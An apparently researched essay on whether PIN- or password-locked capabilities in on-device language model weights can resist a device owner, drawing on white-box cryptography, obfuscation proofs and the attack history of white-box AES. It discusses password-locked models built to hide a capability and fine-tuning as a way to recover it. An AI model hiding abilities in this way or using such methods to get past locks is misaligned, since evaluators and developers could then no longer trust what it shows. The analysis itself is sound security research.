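# White-Box Cryptography and PIN-Locked Capabilities in Distributed Model Weights

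## The question, the attack model and the kinds of lock

White-box cryptography is the study of programs that hold a secret key while running on a machine the attacker controls. The program is usually a cipher in a video player or payment app, but a language model on a phone can raise a similar problem. Suppose a phone's owner downloads a medical assistant that ships as a single file and answers like a much weaker model until someone enters a PIN. The stronger model is, in some sense, already on the phone. Can the owner access it without the PIN, and do the results on white-box ciphers answer that question?

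The PIN in this example is hypothetical, but models of that size are common on phones. Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026) introduced open models that run entirely on the device, and the smallest uses under 1.5 GB of memory on some hardware. The software developer Simon Willison reported in *Google AI Edge Gallery* (2026) that the same model is a 2.54 GB download and runs well on an iPhone. Three months later, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) described a model with 27 billion parameters, compressed from about 54 GB to 3.9 GB to fit on an iPhone 17 Pro.

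Such a file consists mostly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall weights after release and that anyone who has them can study, modify and share them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that no current safeguard gives reliable assurance against people with that freedom. The device holder, the person with full control of the machine and its files, has the same freedom over a PIN-locked model, except where the lock restricts it.

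### What the attacker can see

Cryptographers classify attackers by their access to the program. A black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, though he may choose the inputs. A grey-box attacker also observes some leakage, such as the time a computation takes or the power a chip draws. In the white-box attack model, the attacker can read, run, stop and change the program and see every intermediate value.

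Chow, Eisen and two colleagues (2002) set out the white-box model in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* because older assumptions no longer fitted the software that companies were selling. All four worked at Cloakware, a Canadian company, and had in mind e-books, music, video and pay television. Muir (2013), in *A Tutorial on White-box AES*, gives the typical case. A customer buys a television show, which arrives encrypted, and software on the customer's own device decrypts it. The customer is a legitimate user but may also be the attacker. The key has to be in the device's memory at some point, and the customer can read it there with a debugger. Chow and colleagues judge that a cipher that should take 2^128 operations to break then offers essentially no security.

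In their definition, attack software runs with full privileges on the same machine as the cipher, can watch the cipher execute with the real key, and can inspect and alter any internal detail. As a defence they proposed a form of obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it works as before but is hard to understand from the inside. They turned AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, into a network of lookup tables with the key mixed into the entries, and scrambled each table with a random encoding that the next table undoes.

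An attack model is an assumption about the attacker, and someone still has to derive or observe whether an attack succeeds under it. In the white-box model, the attacker sees the whole program, but this does not necessarily reveal the key. An attacker with a debugger can immediately read the key from an ordinary AES program. Chow and colleagues imagined a single table that lists the output for every possible input under one key. An attacker could read every entry and learn no more than a black-box attacker could, because the table holds only inputs and outputs. The table would be too large to build, at about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes.

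Practical designs lie between those extremes, and each needs its own evidence. The Cloakware group offered no proof for theirs. In a companion paper on an older cipher, *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, they wrote that the strength achievable against white-box threats was "unknown". White-box ciphers have had a poor record since then. Charlès and Udovenko (2025) note in *Haystack ciphers* that many existing protections can be broken with little human effort and no knowledge of the design. This evidence concerns programs that hide cipher keys, so applying it to neural networks requires a further argument or an experiment on a network.

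Machine-learning researchers use "white-box" in a slightly different sense. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a grey-box attacker as one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. A cryptographer would therefore call the phone's owner a white-box attacker, while NIST would probably call him a grey-box one. The difference matters in practice because examples of the restricted behaviour can help an attacker train it back into a model. "White-box" here has the cryptographers' sense, in which the attacker controls the program and may or may not know anything about the training data.

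### Where the secret lies

A PIN prompt looks the same on screen whatever mechanism is behind it. The mechanisms differ in where the secret is stored, which largely determines what someone who has the device but not the PIN must overcome.

The simplest lock is a check in the surrounding program, which compares the PIN with a stored value and runs the full model only if the two match. This gives no protection against someone who can edit the program, because they can remove the check. The weights are also stored complete and readable, so other software can run them without the check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models in general, whose users can "trivially" disable external safeguards such as content filters.

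Encryption is a real obstacle to the device holder. The developer encrypts the weights under a key that is not in the file, and the app either fetches the key from a server or computes it from the PIN. Until the key arrives, the file looks like noise, even to someone with full control of the phone. This is conventional cryptography, and it is strong if the key is long and absent from the device, although a device holder can guess a short PIN and compute the key from it. The protection ends after a successful unlock, because an ordinary processor needs the plain weights in memory to run the model.

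A developer can also put the lock into the model's behaviour. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to show a capability only when a password appears in the prompt. In the training data, prompts without the password had answers from a weak model, and similar prompts with the password around them had answers from a strong one. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The weights respond to the password as a learned pattern, so the program around the model contains no password comparison that an attacker could delete, and nothing in the file is encrypted.

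That work was meant to test whether an auditor could find an ability that a model was hiding, not to protect anything. Its distinction between exhibiting and possessing a capability also applies to the phone. A model exhibits a capability if it produces good answers on typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A password-locked model in its locked mode (the weaker behaviour a model shows without the right PIN, password or key) possesses a capability that it does not exhibit. Greenblatt and colleagues say explicitly that this definition covers only prompting and leaves out abilities that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples) could easily bring out, but a device holder can also fine-tune the model.

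Keyed weights apply the secret to the weights instead of the prompt. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, built models whose key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges a small component in one layer with a matching component in another, and together the swaps move about 5% of the parameters. The public runs the model with the released weights θ, and authorised users run it with C_K(θ), where C_K is the rearrangement that key K specifies. Both versions contain the same numbers in different positions. Shuffling the parts of an ordinary network ruins it, so this lock can't be added to a finished model, and the developers had to train both arrangements together from the start.

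For their model of 650 million parameters, the key takes up at least 12.71 KiB, or roughly 104,000 bits, while a six-digit PIN carries about 20 bits. A PIN could be used to decrypt or generate such a key, but the whole lock would then be only as strong as the step from PIN to key. El Feghali and colleagues also state that they offer no cryptographic proof of security and rely on experiments instead.

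The last place for the secret is secure hardware, a chip or protected processor area meant to keep secrets from the rest of the device and from its owner. This changes the attack model. The device holder still controls the phone's ordinary software, but can again observe only the secure hardware's inputs, outputs and whatever leaks from it. Chow and colleagues took the smartcard as their benchmark for practical security. Companies hand out these cheap circuits with embedded keys in uncontrolled environments, and attackers regularly break them, but many businesses still find them worth the cost. The protection depends largely on what the hardware guards. If it holds only the decryption key and passes decrypted weights to the main processor, the weights are as exposed after unlocking as they would be without the chip.

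Some systems leave the restricted part out of the download and send authorised users an extra set of learned weights. This differs from a lock because the distributed file never contained the restricted part.

### The holder without the PIN and the holder with it

A lock that works well against outsiders who have never had the PIN can still be useless against a paying customer. The customer can already unlock the model, and may want to keep the unlocked version after a subscription ends or pass it to other people.

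White-box cryptography calls the two problems key extraction and code lifting. Key extraction means recovering the secret key from a program that contains it. Code lifting means copying the working program and using it elsewhere without learning its key. *On Provable White-Box Security in the Strong Incompressibility Model* (Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and Lai, 2023) credits earlier work by Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain with pointing out that a program can resist key extraction and still be open to code lifting. In lecture slides, Rivain (2017) called resistance to key extraction the least one could ask for and wrote that code lifting "cannot be avoided".

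Why bother to hide a key, then, if the attacker can simply use the program? Chow and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Their answer was economic: an attacker who goes on using one compromised machine does little damage, whereas one who publishes a key can defeat the protection on every machine that shares it. They had two measures against lifting as well. One was to tie the software to a particular device. The other was to have the surrounding application scramble the cipher's input and unscramble its output, so that the protected component computes

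G ∘ E_K ∘ F⁻¹

in place of the plain encryption function E_K, where F and G are random encodings. A thief who copies only that component has something that does not encrypt or decrypt in the normal way. He would need to work out the encodings, or take much more of the application with it.

The economic answer does not transfer well to language models. A video service's key is valuable because it opens many films, but an attacker who gets one unlocked copy of a model has everything the lock was protecting. With encrypted weights, that copy appears in memory every time a holder with the PIN uses the model. With keyed weights, C_K(θ) is an ordinary set of weights for the same architecture and needs no key once it has been computed. With a password-locked model, the holder can pass on the file and the password together. None of this requires cryptanalysis, so a proof that the key is safe would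 not prevent it. Of the five locks, only secure hardware that keeps both the key and the plain weights out of the holder's reach is meant to prevent this.

### What it would mean to recover the capability

Someone who has the weights but not the PIN could "recover" the locked capability in at least four senses, and a result about one may be little evidence about the others. The best existing vocabulary for these senses comes from *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which studies attackers who try to copy a model on a remote server by sending it queries.

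The attacker might recover the key, which may be the PIN itself, the decryption key or the list of swaps. White-box cryptographers have studied this goal most, and once he has the key he can achieve all his other goals.

A device holder might recover the unlocked model's exact weights without learning the key. Jagielski and colleagues treat this as out of reach for their remote attacker, because many different sets of weights behave identically. For example, doubling the incoming weights of a neuron of the common type they studied and halving its outgoing weights changes nothing an outsider could observe. The device holder is better placed because he has a file to work on.

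An equivalent model would serve the attacker just as well. Jagielski and colleagues define equivalence as Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x, where O is the original and Ô is the copy. This condition is very demanding. They prove that even deciding whether two networks meet it, given both sets of weights, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for doing so is likely to exist.

Or the attacker might settle for a model that does the restricted task with similar accuracy but has different weights and makes its own mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues rank this as the easiest goal in their scheme, since the copy has to get answers right but need not reproduce the original's mistakes. They place fidelity, the share of realistic inputs on which the two models agree, between equivalence and accuracy.

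Their remote attacker can query the full model but cannot see its weights, while the device holder can see all the weights, unless they are encrypted, but has no unlocked model to query. Theorems about how many queries an extraction needs therefore do not apply directly to the phone.

Similar accuracy is also the loosest of the four meanings, and it makes recovery hard to measure. With enough data and computing power, a device holder could teach the restricted skill to a model that never had it, which wouldn't count as breaking a lock. To show recovery, an experiment needs a comparison with a similar model that never learned the skill. El Feghali and colleagues included such controls in their fine-tuning test. There is less doubt about recovery in Greenblatt and colleagues' work, because they put the hidden ability in the model themselves and can measure how it performs with the password.

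This last meaning has no counterpart in ciphers. A decryption key with a few wrong bits produces garbage, so work on white-box ciphers can treat success as all or nothing. But to someone who wants a locked medical assistant, one that is nearly as good is worth nearly as much, and they may obtain it without recovering the key, the original weights or an equivalent model.

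## What the proofs rule out and what they allow

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) proves that no method can obfuscate every program, in one strict sense of "obfuscate". This is narrower than the common summary, "obfuscation is impossible", which would mean that the device holder in the phone example always wins, at least in principle. A locked model is one particular program, and there are positive results for some particular programs.

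### The ideal that fails in general

One of the paper's motivating examples resembles a locked model. Alice has found a faster way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that does something weaker, such as breaking the RSA cryptosystem, without revealing her factoring method. Ideally, Bob would learn no more from the code than he could from using a sealed box that runs it. Barak and colleagues call this property a "virtual black box", also known as ideal or black-box obfuscation.

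Formally, an obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger and slower. The security condition is that for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for all programs P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1]| ≤ α(|P|)

The attacker gets the obfuscated code. The simulator gets only the length of P and the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, which S^P denotes. Each outputs a single bit, answering a yes-or-no question about the program, and α shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. So if an attacker can answer some yes-or-no question from the code, someone without the code can answer it almost as reliably.

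Barak and colleagues chose one-bit answers because they wanted to rule out even a weak definition. A stronger definition, which let the attacker output anything, would fail immediately because the attacker could output O(P), a working copy of the program. If the function is hard to learn from queries, nobody with query access alone could do the same. Even ideal obfuscation therefore does not prevent code lifting.

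### The pair of programs

The proof starts with two random strings α and β, each k bits long, and two programs that contain them:

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

The first program outputs β when given α. The second takes another program as input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps and checks whether it outputs β.

Suppose an attacker has obfuscated versions of both programs. When he runs the second on the first, he always gets 1, because obfuscation doesn't change what either program does. If C is replaced with a program Z that always outputs zeros, the same attack gives 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k. An attacker who has the code can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly.

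Someone with only query access can't do this. C returns only zeros unless they guess α, and D returns 1 only if they submit a program that outputs β on input α, which they don't have. Their chance of success is exponentially small in k, so no simulator can match the attacker, and the definition can't be met. The argument applies to any obfuscator, because however thoroughly it scrambles C, the result is still a short program that D can run.

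Merging the pair into one program takes a selector that decides which of the two to run. Circuits need more work because a circuit's fixed input length may be too short for its own description. Barak and colleagues handle this with a further construction based on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the resulting family of programs, an attacker can quickly reconstruct a program's original source code from any program that computes the same function, but learns practically nothing about the source code from query access alone.

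### Some programs, or all of them

The theorem shows that no obfuscator works for all programs. Its proof gives a family of programs on which every obfuscator fails, but it does not rule out obfuscating other programs.

Within that family, the result is about as strong as it could be. The obfuscator fails even if it has unlimited time and has to hide only a single bit from a single attacker, both chosen in advance. But Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether some useful class of programs could still be obfuscated.

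The impossibility proofs don't apply to programs whose function an attacker can work out exactly by querying it. Seeing the code would reveal nothing more, so a plain listing of the function counts as an ideal obfuscation. This exception applies directly to short PINs.

### Point functions and digital lockers

A more useful exception is the point function, a program that accepts one secret input and rejects all others. In the standard construction, familiar from password files, the designer picks a random string r, called a salt, and stores it with H(r, α), where α is the secret and H is a hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length string. The program checks an input x by comparing H(r, x) with the stored hash. A digital locker also releases a stored message when the input is correct. It keeps the message combined with a second hash of r and α, which only someone who enters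 α can recompute and remove.

This provably meets the ideal definition if H behaves like a truly random function that everyone can query, an idealisation called the random oracle model. The stored values then look like random strings to anyone who has not hashed the secret. A simulator can therefore give the attacker random strings in their place and, whenever the attacker hashes a guess, submit the same guess to the real program. The attacker sees what he would have seen with the real code. Other constructions avoid the idealisation but need fairly strong assumptions about specific functions.

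The program C in the impossibility proof is a digital locker, but the proof doesn't rule out secure digital lockers. Its attack also needs D, a companion program that contains the same secrets and tests other programs against them. If a locker is distributed without such a companion, the attacker can't carry out this attack.

A PIN lock built from encrypted weights resembles this locker more than it resembles a white-box cipher. The cipher has to use its key on every run without any help from the user, so everything needed to compute with the key is in the file. The PIN comes from outside, and the file needs only enough information to recognise it or to combine with it. Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, arrive at the same distinction from the other direction. They consider an encryption program that works only when the user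 supplies a secret aux, and point out that it could store

k′ = k ⊕ aux

in place of its key k, where ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. With a random aux of full length, the file then contains no information about k at all. They conclude that security of this kind "seems rather unrelated to white-box cryptography". If so, the bad record of white-box ciphers is weak evidence against a lock of this type, since a locked file has no key in it to extract.

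The proofs guarantee useful protection only when the secret is hard to guess. The simulator makes one query for each guess the attacker hashes, so the proof shows only that guessing is the best attack. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, and an attacker with only black-box access can try them all. The function can then be learned from queries, so even a program that printed the PIN and the message in plain text would satisfy the definition of ideal obfuscation.

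Alpirez Bock and colleagues therefore call for either a secret of about 128 bits, which they equate to a password of about 19 characters, or hardware that limits the number of attempts. They also had to assume that the attacker cannot watch the user enter the secret, although the white-box model allows this. They found the exception so arbitrary that they declined to write a formal definition around it.

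Against the paying customer a locker offers nothing, because it hands over its whole message on the right input.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscated program that ran the strong model internally, and never released it, would protect the model better than a locker does. Ideal obfuscation is unavailable as a general method for building such a program, so researchers turned to a weaker notion that Barak and colleagues had also proposed, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It requires that if two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, an efficient attacker cannot tell their obfuscated versions apart.

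The value of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is easier to see in an inefficient version. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes one that searches through all circuits of the given size that compute the same function and outputs the first in a fixed order. Two equivalent circuits of the same size would produce the same output, so the output could not reveal which one the designer had started from. Any comment, shortcut or embedded key that the function itself did not require would be gone. iO therefore conceals whatever some equivalent program of the same size would also conceal.

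Alpirez Bock and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Sahai and Waters. Program P₀ contains a secret key k and computes a pseudorandom function, one whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Some of these functions have a "punctured" key that works on every input except one, z, and does not reveal k. Program P₁ contains the punctured key and the function's output for z. The two programs behave identically, and k cannot be extracted from P₁. Since nobody can tell the obfuscated versions apart, nobody can extract k from the obfuscated P₀ either. The argument needs a function with punctured keys, and it is not clear how to apply it to AES.

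For years, the trouble was that nobody knew how to build iO from assumptions that other cryptographers trusted. Designers postulated new hard problems specially for the purpose, and clever attacks broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, changed this. They proved that iO exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems are hard, in the sense that even attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time can't solve them:

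- SXDH, a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem in groups that have a special pairing operation
- learning with errors (LWE), which involves linear equations with a small error in every one
- learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields, where most of the equations are exact and a few are badly wrong
- the existence of pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits

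All four came from other areas of cryptography and had been studied for years. Earlier work had shown that three of them would suffice together with an unusual kind of pseudorandom generator, whose output is a degree-2 polynomial in the private part of its seed, whereas ordinary generators need a higher degree. Jain and colleagues published the seed masked by LPN noise. Because this noise is zero almost everywhere, a short precomputed correction can repair the few places where it makes the output wrong.

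### What iO would mean for a locked model

Suppose a developer applied iO to a whole locked model, written as

L(p, x) = strong(x) if G(p) = y, and weak(x) otherwise

where p is the password, x the prompt, G a pseudorandom generator that stretches p to twice its length, and y the stored value G(s) for the correct password s. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe a proof technique, again due to Sahai and Waters, that fits this case if s is long and random and the attacker does not know it.

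The first step is to replace y with a random string. The attacker can't detect the change, because he can't distinguish G's outputs from random strings. Almost certainly, no password now produces y, so the strong branch never runs, and the program is equivalent to one that contains only the weak model, padded to the same size. By the definition of iO, he can't tell the obfuscated versions of these two programs apart either. So he can't distinguish the obfuscated locked model from an obfuscated weak model. Fine-tuning it, dissecting it or running it for a century of ordinary computing time would bring him no closer to the strong model than doing the same to a file that never contained it.

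That guarantee is much stronger than any available for ordinary weights, but plain encryption of the strong weights provides it with far less overhead. With a six-digit PIN, both approaches fail because the attacker can compute G(p) for every possible p.

iO would be most useful against a customer who has the password, since the plain weights need never appear in memory. Its guarantee is weaker in this case, however, because the definition covers only differences between equivalent programs, and there is no proof that an obfuscated strong model hides its weights in every useful sense. *Obfuscation* (2026), a survey by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, lists copying as the one major thing that obfuscation cannot prevent. The customer could also query the strong model and train a different model on its answers, as the remote attackers in Jagielski and colleagues' study did.

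### How far iO is from use

No one can currently run iO on anything like a language model. Vitalik Buterin estimates that the provably secure schemes have a running time of more than λ^10, where λ is the security parameter. λ is typically 100 or 120, so this is a factor of at least 10^20. The schemes stack several layers of encryption, each computing on the layer beneath it, and repeat much of the work for every bit of the input.

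Long inputs cause a second problem. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, describe an "input-length barrier", meaning that the security proofs of all known general-purpose constructions lose strength exponentially as the input grows. A prompt of 1,000 characters is about 8,000 bits, so the loss would be on the order of 2^8000, and designers would have to compensate with larger parameters. Jain and Jin's workaround applies to pairs of programs whose equivalence has a proof in a certain formal system. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, have since obtained the same kind of obfuscation from weaker assumptions. Both results are theoretical advances and don't make obfuscation fast.

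Efforts to speed up obfuscation have mostly meant accepting riskier assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one of the slowest steps, the conversion from functional encryption (in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data) to full obfuscation. Decryption within the functional encryption scheme still takes the most time. Vitalik Buterin writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that this design has reduced the running time from "galactic" to "planetary", which is still infeasible. A team at the Ethereum Foundation is trying to build a practical version. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, has a 2026 goal of obfuscating programs with inputs of at least 64 bits (eight characters of text), and lists the project as 10% complete.

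A third approach, local mixing, abandons proofs based on standard problems. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them and repeatedly replaces small portions with equivalent ones. Its supporters hope the design will mature as hash functions did. In *Obfuscation (Part III)*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) calls it a "wild and risky bet", given the many failures of white-box cryptography. That seems fair. Local mixing returns the field to roughly where Chow and colleagues began in 2002, but with more computing power and a longer list of known attacks.

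Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, also note that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. The candidates meant to resist quantum attack build on lattice problems, the family that includes LWE. Hsieh, Jain and Lin, in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, report that cryptanalysis exposed structural weaknesses in the assumptions behind recent proposals, and offer a new assumption in their place. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all the current lattice-based candidates rest on non-standard assumptions, many of them known to be broken. They reduce the general problem to obfuscating pseudorandom functions alone.

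Recent AI results in cryptography have not visibly changed this picture. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports on four lattice papers that Anthropic released on November 30. One describes a quantum attack on the new encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice systems. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some other cryptography used on the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether SXDH or any closely related assumption is affected.

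### Ciphers with no white-box form, and the effect of hardware

Even if iO became efficient, it would not give every cipher a secure white-box version. Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved this by adapting the program that tests other programs. They start with any secure encryption scheme and modify it so that, before encrypting a message, it treats the message as a program and checks on pseudorandom inputs whether that program encrypts exactly as the scheme does. If so, the scheme attaches its secret key to the output.

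The feature is harmless in the black-box setting, because an attacker without the key has no program that encrypts correctly under it and so never triggers the check. In the white-box setting, the vendor gives him such a program. He encrypts the program with itself and reads the key from the output. This works against every white-box version of the scheme that preserves its input-output behaviour. Neither iO nor ideal obfuscation would prevent it, since the leak is part of the function that the obfuscator has to preserve.

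Some secure encryption schemes have no secure white-box form, but others do, as the example with punctured keys shows. The theorem doesn't settle whether AES has a secure white-box form, because AES does not contain a self-test.

Alpirez Bock and colleagues conclude that their impossibility proof does not carry over to hardware-bound programs. In that setting, the encryption program needs a fresh response from a particular device for each message. The device computes that response with a secret that never leaves it. The program cannot encrypt without the device, so when an attacker gives the program its own code as input, the check fails and the key stays hidden.

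A companion paper, *Security Reductions for White-Box Key-Storage in Mobile Payments* by Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues, proves a matching positive theorem. Given iO and a suitable function in the hardware, a payment app can use any secure symmetric encryption scheme, including schemes based on AES. The program derives a key and encrypts only if the hardware's response is valid. In the security game, the attacker holds the complete program and may use the hardware for a while. After losing access to the hardware, the attacker can neither read the user's requests nor produce valid new ones. The paper describes the construction as a validation of the concept that is too inefficient to deploy.

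These two theorems leave a gap between them, because the negative one concerns a contrived scheme without hardware and the positive one concerns a particular kind of application with hardware. Alpirez Bock and colleagues acknowledge this, and they present as speculation their belief that hardware-bound designs will hold up better in practice.

The payment theorem protects an honest phone user from malware or a thief who copies the app and then has to run it somewhere else. With a PIN-locked model, the attacker is the phone's owner, who can keep using its hardware for as long as he likes. Binding the model to the device would stop him from giving away a working copy of the program, provided the plain weights never leave the protected part of the hardware. He could still run the program on his own phone, so the hardware would also have to check or count his PIN attempts. Alpirez Bock and colleagues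 observe that a device able to do this may be secure enough not to need white-box cryptography.

### From programs to neural networks

A neural network is a program, so in a formal sense all of these theorems apply to it. Barak and colleagues extend their impossibility result to threshold circuits of constant depth, assuming that factoring or a similar problem is hard. A threshold gate turns on when enough of its inputs are on, which is close to how the simplest artificial neuron works. Networks are therefore not exempt from the theorem just because they are a restricted kind of program made of simple units.

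But the extension again shows only that some such circuits cannot be obfuscated. The circuits in the proof contain pseudorandom functions and are deliberately built to reveal a secret when given a copy of themselves as input. A language model with a password trained into it has no component that does this. Barak's theorem therefore does not imply that the model's lock must fail.

The positive theorems don't support the opposite inference either, because they concern programs that a designer has put through a specified obfuscator, and training is not one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to answer badly without a password, but they didn't design the procedure to make the strong behaviour hard to find in the weights, and they didn't claim that it was. The same is true of El Feghali and colleagues' rearranged weights.

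The definition of ideal obfuscation covers fine-tuning attacks without any special provision. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the file, asks the resulting model a yes-or-no medical question and reports the answer. If the file were ideally obfuscated, someone who could only send prompts to the locked model would do almost as well. There is no reason to expect this of ordinary weights, because an attacker who has them can adjust the parameters as well as send prompts. How much this helps against a given lock depends on the weights, and no theorem here quantifies it.

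Researchers have also published ways to build cryptographic checks into a network so that only a special input triggers a hidden behaviour. Proofs about these designed checks do not extend to a lock that a model learned from examples.

The theory does apply to encrypted weights, because the cipher encrypts them like any other data. The result about digital lockers holds for a 4 GB model as it does for a folder of photographs, provided the secret is hard to guess.

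## How white-box ciphers have fared against attackers

No theorem settles whether AES has a secure white-box form, so the evidence comes from attempts to build one and attempts to break the results. *WBSLT* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, February 2026) reviews the literature from 2002 to 2025. It identifies eleven papers with concrete white-box schemes for AES and ciphers of similar structure, and attackers had extracted the key from all eleven.

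### A network of tables

AES works on 16 bytes at a time and processes them in rounds, ten of them in the version with a 128-bit key. In each round it combines every byte with a byte of key material, replaces the result according to a fixed public table S, and mixes the bytes together. For one byte x and one key byte k, the first two steps are

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

A byte has only 256 possible values, so a designer can compute T for each of them in advance and store the answers. The program then looks up T(x) and never handles k. This alone hides nothing, because S is public and anyone can work back from a single entry to k. Chow and colleagues therefore wrapped each table in random encodings, which are secret shuffles of the possible values:

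T′ = O ∘ T ∘ I⁻¹

The program gives T′ a scrambled byte. I⁻¹ undoes the scrambling, T performs the AES step, and O scrambles the result. The designer merges all three into one table, so the plain byte never appears in memory. The next table starts by undoing O, so the encodings cancel and the program as a whole still computes ordinary AES.

*White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) explains that each table, taken alone, is statistically independent of the key. Suppose an attacker has T′ and suspects that k is 7. Some input encoding would have produced exactly this table with k = 7, but a different encoding would have produced it with k = 8, because combining a randomly shuffled byte with a constant gives another random shuffle, as likely as the first. All 256 candidates therefore stay equally likely after he studies the table.

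Two compromises weaken the design. The first reduces the size of the tables. A table that combines two encoded bytes needs 2^16 bytes, and AES needs many such tables, so designers usually encode each byte as two separate 4-bit halves, which cuts the table to 2^8 half-byte entries. A bit in one half then no longer affects the encoding of the other half. Chow and colleagues added a layer of linear mixing, which only partly makes up for this.

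The other compromise is in the first and last tables. The first must accept ordinary input and the last must produce ordinary output, so they lack an outer encoding, and the argument about equally likely keys doesn't cover them. The outer encodings that Chow and colleagues proposed against code lifting would close this gap, but the program would no longer compute standard AES, which rules them out in banking and anywhere else that products must work with the standard.

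### Looking at several tables together

Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi broke the white-box AES design in 2004 by studying groups of tables. Inside a group the encodings cancel, as they must for the program to work, leaving a piece of AES with unknown encodings only at its inputs and outputs. The attackers knew exactly what AES computes in that piece, which was enough to determine the encodings and then the key. Trying every key would take 2^128 steps. According to Alpirez Bock and colleagues, the attack took about 2^30, and later improvements reduced that to 2^22, or roughly four million.

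Several designers tried to repair the scheme. One group added deliberate disturbances to the cipher, but in 2010 cryptographers extracted the key in about 2^17 steps. A 2009 design was broken in 2012. Another design used different but equivalent mathematical descriptions of AES, and cryptographers showed in 2013 that it was equivalent to the original 2002 design. The companion design for DES was broken within its first year.

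Some of these schemes stood for three or four years. The eventual attack on the scheme with the disturbances took 2^17 steps, about 131,000, which an ordinary computer completes almost at once. The scheme had lasted because nobody had yet found the right idea, not because it was strong.

### An attack that needs little knowledge of the design

Companies kept selling white-box ciphers after 2004 because the ciphers could still delay attackers. To use the attacks of that period, an attacker had to know what kind of encodings a program used and which tables performed which part of the cipher. Vendors kept this secret, added further obfuscation and changed the design when somebody broke it. An attacker therefore had to spend a long time taking the program apart by hand before applying the mathematical attack. That delay can be worth paying for if the protected data loses its value quickly, as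 with a live football broadcast.

In 2016 Joppe Bos, Charles Hubain, Wil Michiels and Philippe Teuwen cut much of the time an attack takes with differential computation analysis (DCA), which they adapted from attacks on smartcards. A smartcard attacker measures a chip's power consumption while it encrypts. A white-box attacker can instead record the program's memory accesses, without measurement noise. He runs the program on a few dozen to a few thousand known inputs. Then, for each possible value of one key byte, he tests statistically whether the values AES would produce with that byte match anything in the recordings. AES-128 has 16 key bytes with 256 possible values each, so he tests 4,096 guesses.

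The attacker can do all of this without knowing what the tables do. Alpirez Bock and colleagues, whose paper extends the 2016 work, used the method to extract keys from public white-box programs for both AES and DES. They also proved that it works because, with encodings on 4-bit halves, the correct key guess gives a recognisable set of results that distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

The attacker must know either the plain inputs or the plain outputs, so the attack doesn't work on programs whose input and output are both encoded, with a remote server handling the encodings. But for a program that computes standard AES, keeping the design secret no longer delayed attackers much.

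### Four public contests

The WhibOx contests tested how long white-box ciphers could resist attack when their design methods were kept secret. According to the WhibOx website, companies had no academic designs they could trust, so they used home-made ones whose security relied on secrecy. Contest entrants could also keep their methods secret and stay anonymous. They submitted source code containing a key of their choice, and anyone could download it and try to extract the key.

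| Contest | Algorithm | Entries | Outcome | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | all broken | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | 24 broken during the contest, 3 afterwards | past the deadline |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | all broken | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | all broken | almost 5 days |

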